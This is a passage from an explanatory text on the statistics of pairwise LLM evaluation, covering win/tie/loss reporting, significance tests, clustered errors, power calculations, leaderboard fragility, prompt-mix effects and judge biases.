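Using a single tie parameter is a bigger problem when comparing training methods. Models trained from the same starting point, as N's and B's might be, can give nearly identical answers to many prompts. They could tie far more often than unrelated models of the same strength, in which case a tie rate taken from a public leaderboard would underestimate their ties.

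### Publish all three counts

Authors should publish the numbers of wins, ties and losses, because very different results can produce the same percentage. A half-credit win rate of 54% on 500 prompts could come from 270 wins and 230 losses, or from 40 wins, 460 ties and no losses. With the three counts, readers can calculate whichever percentage answers their question.

The team should also explain what it counted as a tie, and give separate totals for "both bad" verdicts and for verdicts that flipped when the responses were reordered. If 50 of N's 60 ties were flipped verdicts, the ties would be better evidence of the judge's sensitivity to order than of how the models compare.

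## Sampling error, significance tests and sample size

N's model scored 54% on one set of 500 prompts. With the same models and judge, it might have scored 51% or 57% on another 500 prompts from the same source. This variation is called sampling error, and it could account for N's entire 4-point margin over 50%.

### Testing the 54%

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from its target quantity because of sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates it by dividing the standard deviation of the individual scores by the square root of the number of scores. N's scores (240 ones, 60 halves and 200 zeros) have a standard deviation of 0.467, so the standard error is 0.467 / √500 = 0.021, or 2.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 49.9% to 58.1%.

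That interval only just includes 50%. The sign test gives a similar result. It leaves out the 60 ties, which favour neither model, and compares N's wins and losses with tosses of a fair coin. In 440 tosses, a fair coin lands heads 220 times on average, with a standard deviation of 10.5. N's 240 wins are 1.91 standard deviations above 220. A fair coin gives a result at least that far from 220, in either direction, about 5.7% of the time. This probability, 0.057, is the p-value. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below 0.05, so N's result is just short of significance.

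The 0.057 comes from a normal approximation. *WavAlign* (2026), a paper on training spoken-dialogue models, instead calculates p-values from the exact coin-toss probabilities of its wins and losses, which for N gives 0.063. N's result is also very sensitive to single verdicts. If the judge had scored one loss as a win, the approximate p-value would have been 0.045.

McNemar's test is the same calculation for answers that are either right or wrong. It ignores the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and tests whether the rest split between the models like fair coin tosses. Its statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, which for N would be (240 − 200)² / 440 = 3.64, and p is again 0.057. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a real borderline case in which two models were 0.46 points apart on 10,042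 questions. The approximate test gave p = 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054. A decision should not depend on which of these formulas the software used.

The calculation of N's p-value of 5.7% assumes that the two models are equally good, so the result cannot also be the probability that they are. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a judgment about which win rates were plausible before the experiment. A Bayesian who thought every decisive-only win rate equally plausible would now put the chance that N's model is ahead at about 97%. This prior makes that figure too high if most new training methods make little difference.

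The confidence interval also needs careful interpretation. If many teams repeated the experiment with fresh prompts, about 95% of their intervals would contain the target quantity. N's interval includes both no advantage and an advantage of 8 points, twice the 4 points observed. It accounts only for sampling error, not for bias in the judge or differences between training runs. Using more prompts would not remove the judge's bias.

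Papers that measure two models against the same third model need a different standard error, because their estimate is the gap between two win rates. Miller's formula for it is

SE_gap = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, for example, Qu and colleagues' Llama model had a win rate of 22.7%, against 19.2% for ordinary DPO. If we treat these as ordinary win rates on 805 prompts, the standard error of the 3.5-point gap is 2.0 points with no correlation and 1.4 with a correlation of 0.5. The gap is significant in the second case but not in the first. Readers can only tell which is closer to the truth if the authors publish the scores for each prompt.

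### Prompts that are not independent

All these calculations assume that each comparison is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose N's 500 prompts actually cover 100 topics, with five prompts on each. If N's model is good at tax questions, it will tend to win all five of them, and the fifth win adds little to the first four. With a within-topic correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

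1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8

The standard error grows by a factor of √1.8, from 2.1 points to 2.8. The 95% interval becomes 48.5% to 59.5%, and p rises to about 0.15. The 500 prompts give about as much precision as 278 unrelated ones.

In practice nobody has to guess the correlation. The clustered standard error takes it from the data:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_topics ( Σ_prompts (score − win rate) )² )

Within each topic, we add up how far each score lies above or below the overall win rate, then square the total. The positive and negative distances mostly cancel if the scores in a topic are unrelated, but they add up to a large total if N's model wins or loses whole topics at a time. Miller applied this method to the scores of Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The standard error tripled on DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, and nearly doubled on MGSM, which repeats the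 same maths problems in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by only 10%.

Lee found that clustering by prompt changed the standard errors for Arena votes by less than 0.1%. This is unsurprising, since over 99.9% of the prompts for a given pair of models appeared only once. Lee's check would not detect a correlation between different prompts on the same subject.

Even a tiny correlation within subjects can greatly increase the number of questions needed to compare two models. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark, into their 14 subjects. For two neighbouring models on its leaderboard, the correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject the design effect was over 31, which raised the number of questions needed to separate the models from 432 to 13,621. This correction is appropriate if the 14 subjects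 represent a wider range of subjects. If they are the only subjects of interest, the differences between them are not sampling error.

Asking for several judgments on each prompt creates the same dependence. Suppose the judge gave ten verdicts on each of N's 500 pairs of responses, with the same overall percentages. Treating these as 5,000 independent comparisons would cut the standard error to 0.7 points and the p-value to about one in a billion. But if all ten verdicts on each pair were identical, the extra 4,500 would add no information.

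Fresh responses to the same prompts are more useful, provided the team first averages the scores for each prompt. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and further repeats can bring the total reduction to at most two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions will reduce it.

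The bootstrap is an alternative to these formulas. A program draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the win rate. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. All the verdicts on a prompt have to stay together, and if the prompts are grouped by topic, the program should draw whole topics. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average. The bootstrap is more useful for a statistic such as a length-controlled win rate, whose standard error has no simple formula.

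### Small samples

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the averages of large samples are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this interval on simulated evaluations. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, and clustered standard errors did not solve the problem when data were scarce.

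The problem is smaller for close contests than this suggests. Bowyer and colleagues drew true success rates evenly from 0 to 100%, and the approximation is worst near the ends. At a true win rate of 50%, with 100 comparisons and no ties, the interval contains the true rate about 94% of the time. But if a model wins all 20 of its comparisons, the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if 20 comparisons left no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that gives 84% to 100% in this case.

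*Towards Spec Learning* (2026) compares DPO with its proposed alternative on six datasets, using 100 comparisons on each, and reports Wilson intervals. The interval for the alternative's win rate lay above 50% on five datasets and included 50% on the sixth. With 100 comparisons and no ties, a model must win at least 60 for the interval to lie above 50%, so a sample this size can only establish large wins. On a separate psychotherapy dataset, the judge returned no usable verdict for around 70% of the pairs, and the paper rightly calls those results suggestive. A wider interval would account for the smaller sample, but not for the possibility that the judge skipped a particular kind of conversation.

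### How many comparisons are enough

A team can avoid an inconclusive result by choosing its sample size from the difference it wants to detect. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. The calculation is short. Near 50%, and without ties, the standard error is 0.5 / √n. A result is significant at the 5% level if the observed margin exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true margin is m, 90% of observed margins will be larger than m minus 1.28 standard errors. For 90% power, these two thresholds must coincide:

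m − 1.28 × 0.5/√n = 1.96 × 0.5/√n

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4m²) = 2.63 / m²

The margin m is a proportion, so a 5-point margin is 0.05. Halving the margin quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The table gives rounded figures, along with the numbers needed for 80% power.

| True win rate | Comparisons for 90% power | Comparisons for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 26,300 | 19,600 |
| 52% | 6,600 | 4,900 |
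| 54% | 1,640 | 1,230 |
| 55% | 1,050 | 785 |
| 60% | 263 | 196 |
| 70% | 66 | 49 |

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests whether medical LLM judges favour their own answers, calculated that it needed about 114 observations to detect a 65% win rate with 90% power. The rule above gives 117. The paper had more than enough, with 620 questions in one setting and 200 scenarios in the other. Teams that compare training methods usually want to detect much smaller differences. With one verdict per prompt and no ties, AlpacaEval's 805 prompts give 90% power only for margins of at least 5.7 points. The minimum is 7.3 points for Arena-Hard's 500 prompts and 18 for MT-Bench's 80.

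If N's model has a true win rate of 54% and 12% of comparisons are ties, the team's test on 500 prompts had a 48% chance of producing a significant result. Raising that chance, known as the test's power, to 90% would have required about 1,450 prompts.

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. In 500 comparisons without ties, a model needs a win rate of at least 54.4% for its lead to be significant. If its true win rate is 52%, any significant win will show more than twice its true margin over 50%. When journals and authors favour significant results, the published margins of small studies tend to be too large.

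Most of Lee's 34 heavily tested Arena pairs were easy to separate, with a median margin of 32 points, which takes only 26 votes to detect. But the six pairs (17.6%) within 10 points of an even split had a median margin of 7.2 points, which takes 506 votes. A test with 200 votes would miss a margin of that size almost half the time. Three of the 15 pairs in MT-Bench's human labels were also this close, and their median margin of 3.7 points takes 1,878 judgments to detect.

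These are small numbers of pairs, so the proportions could easily be different elsewhere. In a dataset of votes on computer code, Lee found that 41% of 66 pairs had win rates within 10 points of 50%. That percentage is very rough, because some of the pairs had only ten decisive votes, which gives a standard error of 16 points. Close pairs matter more than their frequency suggests, because a new training method and its baseline usually start from the same model and are likely to have similar win rates.

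Lee also proved that allocating votes strategically seldom helps. If the difference between two models is spread thinly over all kinds of prompts, no strategy does much better than sampling each kind in proportion to its frequency. Using a curated set of prompts can help, because results vary less from prompt to prompt. In Lee's data, this variance was about 1.5 times higher on Arena than on MT-Bench. But a curated set also changes what is measured, so the more precise estimate may be of something less relevant.

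Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and putting its margin into the formula, which is risky because so small a pilot gives an imprecise margin. In his example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, which implies a full study of 731 comparisons. But the 95% interval for that pilot runs from about 42% to 70%, so the true margin might be zero, or large enough to need only 66 comparisons. It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest margin that would change a decision, and to use the pilot mainly to estimate how often ties occur and to find faults in the procedure.

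### Showing that two models are equally good

A non-significant result can mean that the models are close or that the sample was too small, and with a small enough sample no difference can reach significance. If N's team had found p = 0.4, it might have written that the two methods perform equally well, but Lee's figures show why that would be a mistake.

To support a claim of "no difference", the team has to say beforehand how large a difference it would ignore. Suppose it chooses 3 points. It then tests whether the data rule out a win rate of 47% or lower, and separately whether they rule out 53% or higher. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the team can claim equivalence within 3 points. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 47% and 53%. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a 95% interval, which is stricter,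 and advises authors to base the limit on a practical requirement instead of a round number.

If N's model had won 220 comparisons, tied 60 and lost 220, its win rate would be 50%, with a 90% interval from 46.5% to 53.5%. The team could then claim equivalence within 5 points but not within 3. It would need about 3,000 comparisons without ties to have a 90% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points, even if the true win rate were 50%.

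Few authors do this. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model, which uses less memory, performs as well as the original. None had stated a numerical limit in advance. Singh's proposed remedy is sound, but its formula gives too small a sample. When the models are equal, the power is about 60% instead of the intended 80%, because the formula doesn't account for the need to pass both tests.

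A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, set a 10-point limit for treating its two language versions as equivalent. Four of 12 models did significantly better in one language by McNemar's test, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, so the paper counts the versions as equivalent for those models too.

Two models with the same average score can still succeed on different problems. Singh compared two ways of compressing the same model on 1,000 maths problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, but on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. Similarly, two models could each win 50% of their comparisons even if one is much better at writing and the other is much better at maths.

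### Stopping early and testing everything

Suppose N's team tests its results after every 100 prompts, up to 500, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. Each test has a 5% false-positive rate, but if the models are equally good, the team will announce a significant difference about 14% of the time because it can test up to five times. Collecting another 100 prompts because p was 0.057 also raises the false-positive rate, since it adds another test.

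The simplest protection is to fix the number of prompts in advance. This is difficult for public leaderboards, where votes keep arriving and anyone can check the results at any time. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) points out that ranking methods generally assume a fixed amount of data. Anytime-valid tests use a stricter threshold that stays valid however often people check. Kotawala found that this roughly doubled the number of questions needed on MMLU-Pro. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) argues that testing as the data arrive can still save effort overall because clear differences appear early, though the stopping point will vary between runs.

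A team can also stop testing when its estimate is precise enough, as *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes. This works well for win rates near 50%, because the width of the interval then depends almost entirely on the number of prompts and ties rather than on which model is winning. The prompts should be in random order, or the team may stop before reaching the hard ones.

Testing many measures at once also makes a false positive more likely. If N's team compares the models on ten unrelated measures and none has a real difference, it still has a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Picking the best of several trained variants causes a similar problem. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten would need p below 0.005. Holm's version is less strict. It applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, then 0.05/9 to the next smallest,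 and so on until one fails. Kotawala calculated that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the required sample by 2.1. Authors can limit this increase by naming one main measure before they see any results.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Even very large samples can leave the top of a leaderboard undecided. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change a ranking. They used an approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed them and recalculated the Bradley–Terry scores exactly. Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of these votes, one of the GPT-4 models had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have a large influence on the scores because the Bradley–Terry model assigns them a very low probability.

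Other leaderboards were somewhat more robust. Removing 18 of 10,501 votes changed the leader on a web-development arena, and removing 92 of 3,355 human judgments changed it on MT-Bench. Rankings based on LLM judges were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on human judges. Tamara Broderick, the paper's senior author, told MIT News that many of the influential votes looked like user errors, such as misclicks.

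Huang and colleagues deliberately removed the votes that hurt one model most, whereas sampling error adds and removes votes at random, so their result does not show that sampling error could easily have produced the opposite ranking. A lead can be vulnerable to one and not the other. N's lead is not significant, yet reversing it would require deleting 41 of its 240 wins, or 8% of all the comparisons. By contrast, a 50.2% win rate in a million comparisons without ties is highly significant (p is about 0.00006), but deleting 0.4% of the comparisons would reverse it. The share that must be deleted is about twice the win rate's margin over 50%, whatever the sample size. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), which developed the underlying method, also found that removing under 1% of the data could reverse results in economics that had small standard errors.

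Huang and colleagues showed that the top two models were nearly level and that a few unusual votes determined their order. Basketball ratings are similarly fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. The method is most useful for finding votes worth rechecking.

Arena now publishes a rank spread next to each model's rank to show how uncertain the order is. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of its own. The scores below are invented.

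| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1500 | 1494–1506 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Q | 1492 | 1487–1497 | 2 | 1–2 |
| R | 1480 | 1475–1485 | 3 | 3–3 |

Arena treats models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, as those of P and Q do. This rule is cautious because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is significant. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 8-point gap between P and Q has a standard error of about 4 points, which gives p = 0.04. Someone choosing between P and Q should test the difference directly, ideally on prompts like their own.

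## How the choice of prompts changes the winner

Testing more prompts from the same source would help show whether N's lead is real for prompts of that kind. A different mix of prompts could still produce a different winner. Most prompt sets combine several kinds of request, or strata, and the overall win rate is a weighted average of the win rates on each:

W = w₁W₁ + w₂W₂ + … + w_kW_k

where W₁ is the win rate on the first stratum, w₁ is that stratum's share of the prompts, and the shares add up to 1.

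Suppose 350 of the team's 500 prompts are ordinary chat messages and the other 150 are requests that call for caution, such as questions about drug doses. N's model wins 60% of comparisons on the chat messages and 40% on the others.

| Ordinary chat | Requests that call for caution | N's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 70% | 46% |

Neither model changes from row to row. N wins, draws or loses depending only on the mix of prompts.

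If 12% of comparisons in each stratum are ties, the 95% intervals for the win rate are about 55–65% for ordinary chat and 33–47% for requests that call for caution. N's model is then significantly better at ordinary chat and significantly worse when caution is needed, even though its overall win rate of 54% is not significantly above 50%. If the method is supposed to improve alignment, the worse result on caution may matter more.

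No set of weights is neutral. If a team counts every prompt in a benchmark equally, each kind of prompt is weighted by how many of them the person who assembled the benchmark included.

### What common prompt sets contain

| Prompt set | Where the prompts come from | What it has little of |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 instructions from five older test sets | Harmful requests |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult prompts from Arena users | Easy, everyday requests |
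| WildBench | 1,024 difficult tasks from logs of real chatbot conversations | Easy, everyday requests |
| Live Arena | Whatever visitors type | Specialised work |
| Arena Expert | The hardest prompts from expert users | Ordinary requests |

AlpacaEval includes prompts that Anthropic collected to test helpfulness, but not the companion set of prompts meant to elicit harmful responses. None of the five sets in the table specifically tests how models handle requests that call for caution. If N's team used only AlpacaEval, it might report a win rate close to 60%. Some teams measure harmlessness separately, as Qu and colleagues did using Anthropic's harmful requests.

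Researchers still use several of these sets. *AERO* (2026) and *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), both from November, report results on AlpacaEval 2. The latter uses GPT-4o instead of the benchmark's usual judge, and warns that this makes its win rates not comparable with those on the public leaderboard or in other papers. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) both use the second version of Arena-Hard, and the latter reports separate scores for hard prompts and creative writing. The live site is still running, and Arena (2026) introduced an evaluation of AI agents in June.

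Live traffic represents the people who visit Arena. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted the prompts behind 135,634 Arena votes by topic and found that about 30% concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 were simple greetings such as "hi there". The two models' replies to these often barely differed, yet users picked a winner 79% of the time. Another 205 prompts asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a popular test of chatbots. Queries in SQL, a language for searching databases, make up only 0.6% of Arena prompts, according to *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025). A company that mostly needs SQL would therefore learn little from the overall ranking.

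Jung and colleagues also ranked the models separately in each of 53 topic categories. In some, such as home maintenance, the order closely matched the overall ranking, with correlations above 0.93, but for data processing and analysis the correlation was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Chance would cause some reshuffling in small categories, but it is unlikely to explain why minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall and first in maths, where it had 138 wins and 30 losses.

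In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed 108,176 comparisons from a chat application run by the data company Scale. Users' professions affected which models they preferred, even after controlling for topic. For instance, software engineers rated Claude 4.5 models higher for coding than other users did. This could be because engineers ask for different code or because they judge it differently. These explanations are hard to separate because the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers.

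### General and expert prompts

In November 2025, Arena launched a ranking based only on the hardest prompts from expert users. Arena's *Studying the Frontier*, published that December, compared the general and expert scores of 139 models, after adjusting for the style of their answers. Two leading models of the time changed places:

| Model | General score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
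| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

On the Elo scale, these scores predict that Opus would win 49% of comparisons with Grok on general prompts and 65% on expert ones. Replacing about one in 20 general prompts with expert prompts would be enough to put Opus ahead.

"Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, had a median expert score 15 points above their general score, while the median for other models was 9 points below. But the version of Opus 4.5 without thinking gained the most, at 85 points. As in Scale's data, experts both wrote the prompts and judged the answers, so harder questions may explain only part of the change.

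Training methods can also change rank between benchmarks. *AERO* compares four ways of training a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on preferences. On AlpacaEval 2, the four trained models had length-controlled win rates of 38.9–44.4%, compared with 29.7% for the starting model. On Arena-Hard, the starting model ranked above two of the four, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Qu and colleagues found a much larger reversal between the same two benchmarks. Neither result isolates the effect of the prompts, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

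### Resampled and reworded prompts

Drawing new prompts from the same source usually matters less than changing the source. For heavily tested pairs of Arena models, Lee found a correlation of 0.93 between the margin after 50 votes and the final margin. The correlation somewhat overstates stability, since the final margin includes the first 50 votes. Most of these pairs also had large margins, and the leader would change more often between closely matched models.

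Rewording a question while keeping its meaning can also affect the ranking. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each of the 80 MT-Bench questions. For each of the five wordings, a GPT-5 judge compared every pair among 20 models. The verdicts for one wording form a comparison graph, with an arrow from each winner to the loser. Some graphs contain loops, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so no ranking can fit all the verdicts. Within each question category, the researchers kept the half of the graphs with the fewest short loops. They then calculated rankings from samples of those graphs.

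They measured each ranking's distance from Arena's as (1 − ρ) / 2, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. The distance is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for opposite rankings.

| Wordings used | Distance with GPT-5 as judge | Distance with M-Prometheus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Original and paraphrases | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Those with the fewest loops | 0.056 | 0.070 |

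With GPT-5 as judge, the correlation with Arena's ranking rises from 0.85 to 0.89. Paraphrasing alone accounts for less than a third of the improvement. The rest comes from dropping graphs, which can remove whole questions as well as bad wordings. When Huang, Sun and Yang kept at most one wording per question, the distance was 0.072, almost the same as with the original wording. That version retained fewer graphs, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but it suggests that the choice of questions mattered more than their wording. Dropping questions also changes the quantity being estimated, because users may still ask questions on which the judge gives contradictory verdicts.

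A better ranking of 20 models may not help much when comparing N and B. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that automatic rankings become much less accurate when the models are similar.

Larger changes in wording can have larger effects. *A Survey on Multimodal Benchmarks* (2024) reports the accuracy of 21 models on questions about charts, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The instruction hardly changed the median score, but it reversed the ranking within 27 of the 210 pairs of models.

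Researchers can also reword the judge's instructions while keeping the users' prompts the same. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording changed models' ranks in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings on a factual task, but never on MT-Bench. Stable ranks on one prompt set are therefore weak evidence that ranks will be stable on another.

### Larger margins on curated sets

A curated set can increase the margin by leaving out prompts that do not distinguish the models. Suppose that on half of live prompts the two answers are equally good and the judge picks at random, and that N's model wins 58% of the rest. Its win rate is 54% on live traffic and 58% on a curated set without the uninformative half. For 90% power, the curated test needs about 410 comparisons and the live test needs about 1,640. But someone who sends the full mix of prompts would prefer N's answer only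 54% of the time.

Lee attributes the larger margins on curated sets to their lower variance between prompts, typically 0.066 on MT-Bench against 0.102 on Arena for pairs of models tested on both. This difference in variance probably overstates the effect of curation. Almost every Arena prompt received only one vote for a given pair, so the win rate on that prompt could only be 0% or 100%. The Arena figure therefore includes the randomness of single votes as well as real differences between prompts. MT-Bench averages several judgments per question, which reduces that randomness.

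The evidence for larger margins is also mixed. When Lee drew 50 judgments at a time, the median MT-Bench result was 6.6 standard errors from an even split, compared with 3.9 on Arena. Yet in his table of margins, the median is 28.5 points on MT-Bench and 32.1 on Arena. The two sets of pairs include different models, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the prompts. Lee warns that margins from curated sets may not carry over to open-ended use, and advises teams to plan larger studies than those margins imply.

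### Prompts that resemble one method's training data

A prompt set can favour one method because that method's model was trained on similar prompts. For example, training on Arena conversations can raise a model's win rate on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the same website. If N's training data included Arena conversations and B's did not, a win for N on Arena-Hard could be due to the data rather than the method.

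Training both models on the same prompts removes this advantage, but the result may still apply only to prompts of that kind. That limit may partly explain DPO's drop from 61% to 36% on news articles, since its developers had trained it on Reddit posts. The team behind N should therefore remove test prompts that nearly duplicate training prompts, and report separate win rates for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of request. If N leads only on the familiar kinds, the team has shown that the method works on its training distribution, a narrower claim than most abstracts make.

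### Reporting results by kind of prompt

The team should first name the population it cares about, such as "questions that adults ask a general-purpose chatbot". It should then choose the strata and their weights before seeing the results. Otherwise it could try several mixes and publish the one in which N does best.

Reporting a win rate and interval for each stratum lets readers apply their own weights. If N's model won more than half of the comparisons in every stratum, no choice of weights could reverse the result. In the example, the lead disappears once requests that call for caution make up half the mix. Reporting that break-even point is often more useful than giving the overall win rate to another decimal place. On the chart questions, moving 9.4 percentage points of weight from fact-checking to hypothetical questions made two Gemini models tie. When the models reasoned step by step,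 a tie required moving 26.2 points.

The team should also show the range of results over plausible weights. If requests that call for caution could make up 10% to 60% of use, N's win rate would range from 58% to 48%, and the team could not say which model is better overall without a narrower estimate of how common those requests are.

Rare kinds of request need extra prompts. If only 2% of users' requests called for caution, a random sample of 500 would contain about ten of them, and the standard error of their win rate would be about 14 points. The team could instead test 250 prompts that call for caution and 250 that don't, then weight the results by each kind's real share of requests. If 30% of requests called for caution, this would reduce the standard error for those requests from 3.7 to 2.9 points and raise the overall standard error only slightly, from about 2.0 to 2.2. Any ordinary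 prompt set would still miss some failures because they are too rare.

Weights can reasonably reflect how much harm a bad answer could do, as well as how often each kind of request occurs. If 2% of requests call for caution, weighting by frequency gives N an overall win rate of 59.6%, but a bad answer about a drug dose can do far more harm than a dull reply to a greeting. People will disagree about how much extra weight those requests deserve, so reporting their win rate separately is clearer than including a value judgment in one average.

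Several tools make this kind of reporting easier. Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets users choose and weight categories of Arena prompts and watch the ranking change, and tried it with ten practitioners. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* trains a model to predict a separate ranking for each prompt, then averages the predictions over a user's own prompts. However, finer categories contain fewer votes each. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) calculated how the ranks of five Arena models changed with prompt length and gave a confidence set for each rank. The sets widened as prompts grew longer, and beyond a certain length the data were insufficient to order several of the models. Their method leaves those models unranked relative to each other, which is better than giving a precise-looking order based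 on few votes.

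## What sways human and LLM judges

The team behind N could give the same 500 prompts and 1,000 responses to a different judge and get a different winner. Some of the difference would be noise, which makes verdicts less repeatable but favours neither model. The rest would be bias, a consistent preference for something other than quality.

### How often people agree

People often disagree about which of two responses is better, and the same person sometimes chooses differently when asked again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and chose the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". They were therefore less consistent on close comparisons, which matter most when comparing N and B.

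Suppose each verdict matches a person's settled preference with a fixed probability, and the errors are independent. For two verdicts to agree 68% of the time, that probability would have to be about 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. These errors pull win rates towards 50%. If the person really preferred N's answer on 60% of prompts, N would win only about 56% of comparisons.

How often people agree with each other depends on the task. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 general comparisons. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), annotators choosing the more persuasive of two arguments agreed 56% of the time. The LLM judge matched the human majority 72% of the time, but this is not comparable to the 56% because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's. A fairer test compared the LLM with one annotator at a time, using the remaining annotators as the standard. The LLM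 did at least as well as the annotator in 84% of these comparisons.

Raw percentages include agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) removes it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between raters and is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three people compare each of 400 pairs of responses to dementia caregiving dialogues. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.52 overall and 0.78 when one of the two systems was much easier to beat.

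LLM judges also look worse on this scale. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at only 0.51, although it matched 85% of human verdicts. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, which it estimates at about a third, but by the formula above, 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.77. The 85% excludes comparisons that people called a tie. If kappa includes them, as seems likely, ties explain much of the remaining gap.

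### What people can check and whose preferences count

A rater can easily see whether an answer is clear, polite and in the requested format. To spot a wrong drug dose, the rater needs specialist knowledge or time to look up the right one, and without either may choose the answer that sounds more confident. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that combines votes with the factual accuracy of responses. The accuracy measure would add little if voters reliably noticed errors. Expert raters, such as the professionals in GDPval, can check more, but they are expensive. Whether people's approval tracks honesty or safety is a separate question.

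The choice of raters also determines whose preferences the win rate measures. InstructGPT relied on about 40 contractors, and Chatbot Arena relies on whoever visits the site. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 paid participants to compare 28 models, and sampled them by age, ethnicity, political affiliation and location, which allows separate results for groups such as people over 55. But all the participants lived in Britain or the United States and had signed up to the same survey platform, so the sample still leaves out most of the world's users.

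### Position

The order in which an LLM judge reads two responses can decide its verdict. Norman and colleagues showed their judges each pair in both orders, so a judge without position bias would choose the first response half the time. The distance from 50% ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, and was 8.3 for GPT-5.4. If N and its opponent were equally good and GPT-5.4 always read N's answer first, N would score about 58% or 42%, depending on whether the judge favoured the first or second response.

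The direction of a judge's position bias can change with the task. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, the same judge mostly favoured the second. Among 329 pairs where the order affected its verdict, it chose the response shown second in both orders in 273 and the one shown first in both orders in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but on the summaries it chose the response shown second in both orders in 794 of 908 such pairs. Teams therefore have to measure a judge's position bias on their own prompts rather than look it up.

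Repeating the same question does not reveal a judge's position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias, yet it gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues ran it again, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1.

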